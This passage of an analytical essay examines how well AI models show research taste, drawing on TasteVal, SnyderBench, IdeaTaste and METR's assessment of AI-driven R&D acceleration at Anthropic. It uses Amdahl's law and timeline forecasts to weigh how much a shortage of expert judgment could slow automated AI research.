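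As models approached the level where a good attempt's score flattens out, ordinary gains in score began to count as large reductions in compute. This probably explains part of the acceleration. Final scores may also have accelerated by a smaller amount, but eight tasks are too few to detect this reliably. Chance alone would produce a break as large as the one in the data 12% of the time. Either way, the multiplier doubling every three months doesn't mean that models' research results become twice as good in that time.

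### Is saving computing time the same as taste?

A sceptic could say that TasteVal measures optimization, because it gives the model a metric to improve. Many researchers would say that taste includes choosing the metric and noticing when it is misleading.

The submissions seem to support this objection, but they contain no inventions by experts either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined known parts, and some changed one of the parts. None contained a part new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the tasks, which allow only 40 hours on one processor, more than a difference between models and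 people.

Withholding the score tests the objection better. For four of the tasks, the team told models that a hidden score existed but not how the scoring worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts knew how the scoring worked.

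Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the real score poorly. Finding a good substitute for a missing measure requires taste, and the newer model seems to be better at it.

Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of the objection. They acknowledge that TasteVal leaves out the choice of problems, and they attribute most progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. They define experimental taste as efficiency because a researcher who needs half the computing time has the same effect as a processor that runs twice as fast.

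Efficiency distinguishes judgment from brute force, since a researcher who tries every possible setting will have a low multiplier. But it doesn't measure whether a researcher can recognize that the goal is the wrong one.

Agents have done much worse when they had to turn a broad question into a study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The researchers who wrote those submissions then reviewed the agents' papers. According to R&D World, they gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and criticized weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Two papers are a very small sample, and someone who has just finished studying a question may be hard on a different approach.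 Still, the contrast with TasteVal suggests that models depend heavily on having a clear measure of progress.

### Interpreting results and choosing the next step

Experts were better than models at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

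A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to spend computing time running it, so the team also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. A simple method is to guess that the next score will equal the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because repeated runs differ by chance. The best models perform about halfway between the simple method and a perfect forecaster.

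Some of these weaknesses may be habits that developers can correct without new training. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote down predictions in advance and listed the conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, although the gain could be due to chance.

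Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares models with Anthropic's own researchers at choosing the next step. Anthropic took records of its researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems between January and March 2026, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It gave a model only the work up to that moment and asked it to propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

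Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%, give or take about 8 percentage points.

Anthropic warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since it deliberately chose moments when the human had made a poor choice. In a footnote, it describes the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong. There the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview had the same 20% success rate, its proposals would be better overall only if researchers chose badly in more than about two thirds of cases:

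0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.50, so p > 0.68

where p is the share of moments at which the researcher's choice was poor. Anthropic doesn't say how common such moments are.

The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but could only guess what the model's proposal would have led to. The moments were chosen because the human failed, so almost any other plan might look better. These problems matter less when comparing models with each other, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone. Anthropic concludes that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The best models in TasteVal are newer than Mythos Preview, so the human advantage may have shrunk.

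### Choosing a question worth asking

Hall and Myers created SnyderBench to test how well AI models choose research problems in political science. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies that paired an important question about cause and effect with a convincing way to answer it. Each model wrote 15 proposals after reading summaries of 22 papers as examples of good taste. The papers were by James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was Hall's doctoral adviser.

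Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. The graders were AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. Early models often proposed simply comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, though such states differ in many other ways. Since January 2026, nearly all new models have beaten Snyder's published designs. They look for natural experiments, situations where circumstances outside the researcher's control expose similar people or places to different conditions. According to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the design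 comparisons.

The models did much worse on questions. DoNews reports that only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder, and that no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some of OpenAI's less capable models.

A tendency to choose narrow questions may partly explain why graders gave the models high marks for design but low marks for importance. Narrow questions often allow cleaner studies than broad ones. For example, a lottery that assigns offices to new legislators makes it easy to study whether a better office helps them pass bills, but few political scientists would care about the answer.

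The comparison with Snyder was also uneven, with advantages on both sides. Many of his papers are decades old, so the models could draw on methods that became common after he wrote them. But his questions came from highly cited papers, while the models' questions were not selected this way. A fairer comparison would include the ideas that Snyder considered and dropped.

The human graders also didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers therefore doubt that question quality in their field is a fixed standard that a model could learn. But graders can share a general preference without agreeing on particular pairs. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, and their choices are otherwise independent. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs by chance alone. Such grades could show that Snyder's questions are better on average, but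 would be nearly useless for teaching a model which of two particular questions is better.

Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a much larger project with a similar result. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents each produced a scientific study. In blind comparisons with recent human preprints, raters scored the agents' work higher for rigour but lower for novelty and significance. Baig and colleagues also found that the best model on TASTE agreed with AI safety researchers less often than the researchers agreed with one another.

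### Do models propose what researchers go on to do?

*IdeaTaste* compares models' ideas with later research instead of asking graders which questions are important. Its agents used six models and could search only papers published up to the end of 2025. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, including code generation and automated research. The researchers compared these proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026.

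A language model summarized each idea by its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Another model then checked which parts matched. Because even people in the same field rarely have the same idea, the researchers also compared the 2026 papers with one another to get a human baseline. The models reached about 26% of this baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

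The results for machine-learning systems, the largest area, show where the ideas differed. The figures are for agents that each had a topic and could read other agents' earlier proposals.

| Part of the idea | 2026 papers matched by other 2026 papers | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
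| Approach | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 1.5% | Below 0.1% |

In one example, a paper by human researchers and two proposals addressed the delay that occurs when parts of a language model have to be loaded from slower memory. The researchers retrained the component that chooses which parts to use, so that it would reuse recent ones. One proposal contained the same idea, and the other was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need.

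*IdeaTaste* concludes that models have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on. This seems to contradict SnyderBench, where models were good at designing studies and poor at choosing questions. The disagreement is partly explained by how the two tests judge an approach. In SnyderBench, a good design is one that convincingly answers a question. In *IdeaTaste*, an approach matches only if it is the same invention somebody else came up with, though there may be dozens of other good ones. *IdeaTaste* also used mostly small or openly available models, while SnyderBench included some of the strongest.

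Matching later papers is a useful standard because publication records show what researchers chose to do, and a model can't easily get a match through persuasive wording. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison across 52 topics but more accurately calls the skill forecasting. A model can forecast well by following fashion, as can a judge trained on citations, and it would get no credit for a brilliant idea that nobody else had thought of.

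*IdeaTaste* addressed this problem by having eleven experienced reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them human papers and half AI proposals, without knowing the source. On expected success, the reviewers scored unmatched proposals 26 points out of 100 below comparable human papers, and matched proposals 15 points below. This is some evidence that the unmatched proposals were not overlooked opportunities, since reviewers might have rated those well.

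But the number of human ideas a model matches can be a misleading measure of its taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

Guessing the source could also have influenced the reviewers' scores. They identified 86% of the AI proposals as machine-written, though they suspected 39% of the human papers too. They were also predicting how well the proposals would turn out, and reviewers in Si's earlier study had overestimated AI ideas when making such predictions. To find out whether the unmatched proposals are worse, someone would have to carry out a random sample of them.

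### Where did the models' taste come from?

None of these tests shows how a model acquired its taste, and the developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data. Opus 5.5 may have learned to design experiments from published papers, practice on automatically scored research tasks, records of Anthropic's own researchers, or problems and grades bought from specialists.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. The multiplier began doubling faster in December 2025, while sales of expert data were growing quickly, but some of that data was unrelated to research. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models for experimental taste. If so, the skill could be a by-product of general improvement, though general training could also include a lot of expert data.

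Models do best when they have a score to improve and worst when experts disagree about what is good. We would expect this pattern if they had learned most of what they know about research from automatic rewards, but also if they had learned it from experts, because companies mostly buy expert tasks with checkable answers.

Every model in SnyderBench received expert input in its prompt, in the form of summaries of Snyder's papers. The summaries can't explain why newer models did better, because GPT-4 received them too and still wrote poor designs. They might explain some of the newest models' success, and Hall and Myers could measure how much by rerunning the test without the summaries.

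To measure the effect of expert data in training, a developer could train two copies of the same model, leave specialists' data out of one, and test both on TasteVal's tasks. The copy without that data should receive an equal amount of other training in its place, or any difference might come only from the other copy's extra training. Only a company that knows which of its data came from specialists could run this experiment, and none appears to have published one.

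## How much would a shortage of expert judgment slow automated AI research?

A shortage of expert judgment could slow automated AI research in two ways. People may still have to make some decisions in each project, so fast agents would spend much of their time waiting for them. People may also have to supply the labels that would teach the next model to make those decisions itself, and if they can't supply enough, agents will have to keep waiting for people for longer.

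### Agents that wait for people

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days. Researchers spent 10 of them deciding what to test and which results to believe, and 90 writing code, running experiments and analysing data. If AI agents do the second part 20 times faster, it takes 4.5 days, and the whole project takes 14.5. In general, if a share s of the work stays at human pace and the rest becomes k times faster,

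speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

With s at 10% and k at 20, the project is about 6.9 times faster. It can never be more than 10 times faster, because the 10 days of human decisions remain even if the agents take no time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The formula's limit on speedup applies only if the human share is fixed. Doubling the agents' speed again would make the project 8.2 times faster than it originally was. If people instead made their decisions twice as fast, perhaps because agents prepared better summaries, the project would take 9.5 days, which is 10.5 times faster than the original and above that limit.

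A laboratory can also have a researcher make the decisions for one project while agents carry out another. Each project still takes 14.5 days, but the researcher now finishes one every 10 days instead of every 100.

Agents can also replace some judgment with more experiments. If an expert's ideas work half the time and a model's work one time in ten, the model needs five times as many experiments to find the same number of good ideas. A laboratory can run the extra experiments when each takes minutes on one processor, but not when each takes a month on thousands of processors.

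The formula may overestimate the speedup for large experiments. Suppose 30 of the 90 days were spent waiting for training runs that agents can't speed up. The project would then take 43 days, only 2.3 times faster than before.

### Researchers' records as training data

AI companies already employ experts in AI research. In the TASTE study, one usable comparison between proposals took about an hour of expert time, but a researcher who works with agents makes judgments all day as part of the job.

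For example, an agent might suggest three reasons why a training run keeps crashing. The researcher picks one to investigate, and by the next day the logs show whether it was the cause. The record now contains both the expert's judgment, made before anyone knew the answer, and the outcome. Expert ratings of untested ideas lack the outcome, and citation counts don't show what anyone expected beforehand.

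If 1,000 researchers each made five recorded choices per working day, they would produce about 1.25 million such records in a year, more than the number of pairs in the citation study. Most would be minor choices, such as which failed run to restart.

The records may also contain knowledge that nobody outside the company has. Epoch AI points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. The forum post *Research is exploration* argues that taste consists of rules of thumb drawn from experience with experiments, and that some of this experience can be second-hand, from textbooks or interviews. If that is right, a model could learn some taste from the company's records without repeating the experiments.

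There is little public evidence that companies train models this way. Anthropic used its researchers' sessions with Claude to test whether models could choose a better next step, so it has suitable records and a way to find the important moments in them. Those moments could also serve as training examples, but Anthropic has described using them only for the test.

One obstacle is that these records, like published ones, leave out the results of ideas that nobody tried. A company could test a random sample of the ideas its researchers rejected, but only where experiments are cheap.

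The most important decisions are also the hardest to learn from. A company may choose the design of a major training run only a few times a year. If the new model combines fifty changes and turns out well, its success doesn't show which of the fifty were good ideas.

Records of researchers' decisions on agents' plans may become less informative as agents improve. The log looks the same whether a busy researcher accepted a plan because they thought it was excellent or because they hadn't read it closely. A model trained on such approvals would partly learn from earlier models' choices.

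Secrecy is another problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. A model trained on Anthropic's research records might reveal similar information to customers. Anthropic could reserve that model for its own staff, who have the most use for it.

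### How forecasts treat research taste

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model (AI Futures, 2025) treats research taste as a separate skill from coding. It first predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's whole coding staff. It then predicts how long AI will take to match the taste of the best human researcher, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers.

The length of that second period depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly its taste improves. If taste lags behind coding, agents can write far more experiments than the company has computing power to run. Further improvements in coding then speed up research less and less, and progress depends on choosing more informative experiments.

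After AI has automated all the research, taste also affects whether progress keeps accelerating. The forecasters consider a case in which only taste improves, with no extra computing power and no better coding. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% it takes less than 70% as long.

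If the first doubling took 12 months, the first three would take about 44 months with b at 1.2 and 26 months with b at 0.7. The difference then grows quickly. At 0.7, an endless series of doublings would take only 40 months in total, though physical limits would prevent this in reality. In the full model, growth in computing shortens these times.

The forecasters used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other measures to estimate how quickly its research taste would improve. If most of those measures have clear scores, the forecasters may have overestimated how quickly AI will improve at judgments on which experts disagree. They also assumed that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so their model can't directly represent a shortage of expert labels. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032,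 mainly because of possible model errors and data bottlenecks.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that learning from a company's whole fleet of deployed agents might compensate for models' need for so much data. A company could try the same sort of learning from its own researchers' daily work. Kokotajlo also guesses that by the time agents make coding ten or a hundred times faster, their research taste will be improving significantly.

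In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa does not model taste as a separate skill. He regards the taste needed for everyday research as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and ignores the rarer kind needed later. His model uses Amdahl's law to calculate the speed-up from automation as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI has automated. He assumed f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times.

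Kwa's model never reaches full automation, but its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He concludes that AI could transform research even if it never acquires superhuman taste. In his model, a shortage of expert judgment could still slow the growth of the automated share, f. But Kwa found that slow automation delayed 99% automation past 2036 only under fairly extreme assumptions. In one such case, AI must become more than 37 times as efficient to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%, and returns to research diminish steeply.

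Neither forecast is precise enough to settle how much taste matters. Kwa notes that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Model, about how quickly AI systems become able to handle longer tasks, can move its predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. Their main measurement was a combined index of scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

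METR combined this with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, based on judgment rather than measurement.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers had seen early signs that it might soon do so. A shortage of expert judgment therefore hadn't stopped AI from speeding up research considerably, at least where the company's own researchers could supply that judgment.

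Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Developers improve models by using more computing to train them as well as by finding better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

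Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of the amount of work, so making it two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up.

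By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that stays at its old pace made up at most 10% of the original total. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, either Anthropic's agents have already taken over most of the researchers' work, or they also help people decide faster. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rival explanation. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models as the cause, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computing used for research. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing for experiments. He uses a model in which

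rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Effective labour would have had to increase about 3.5 times to double the rate on its own, but only to double if computing for experiments also doubled. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below 50%. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Anthropic might not have bought the additional computing if AI hadn't made it more useful.

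*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how carefully METR considered research taste or a lack of expert labels.

### Verifiable and open-ended research

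METR's tests suggest that individual models have uneven abilities. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. In September, METR (2026) found that the newer Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

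Also in September, METR (2026) published an evaluation of whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One of its five tests was a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, which has an objective score, and another used rated conceptual arguments, which have none. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, six weeks before METR's higher estimate.

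Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research measure only verifiable tasks. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in which reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. The study shows a gap, but showing that it is growing would take repeated tests, which they plan to run regularly.

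METR's assessment doesn't contradict them, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks and left the connection to other abilities uncertain. But much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making training faster or raising a benchmark score. AI could therefore speed up AI research a great deal while remaining poor at open-ended work. It would be harder for AI to speed up a field like political science this way.

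Cotra's assumption that work and computing matter equally lets us estimate roughly how much the remaining human share would slow research. If 10% of the work stays at human pace, researchers' work can become at most 10 times faster and progress on algorithms about 3.2 times faster. If only 1% stays at human pace, those limits rise to 100 times and 10 times. With the same computing for experiments, a shortage of expert judgment that kept the human share at 10% instead of 1% could reduce the maximum rate of progress by about two thirds.
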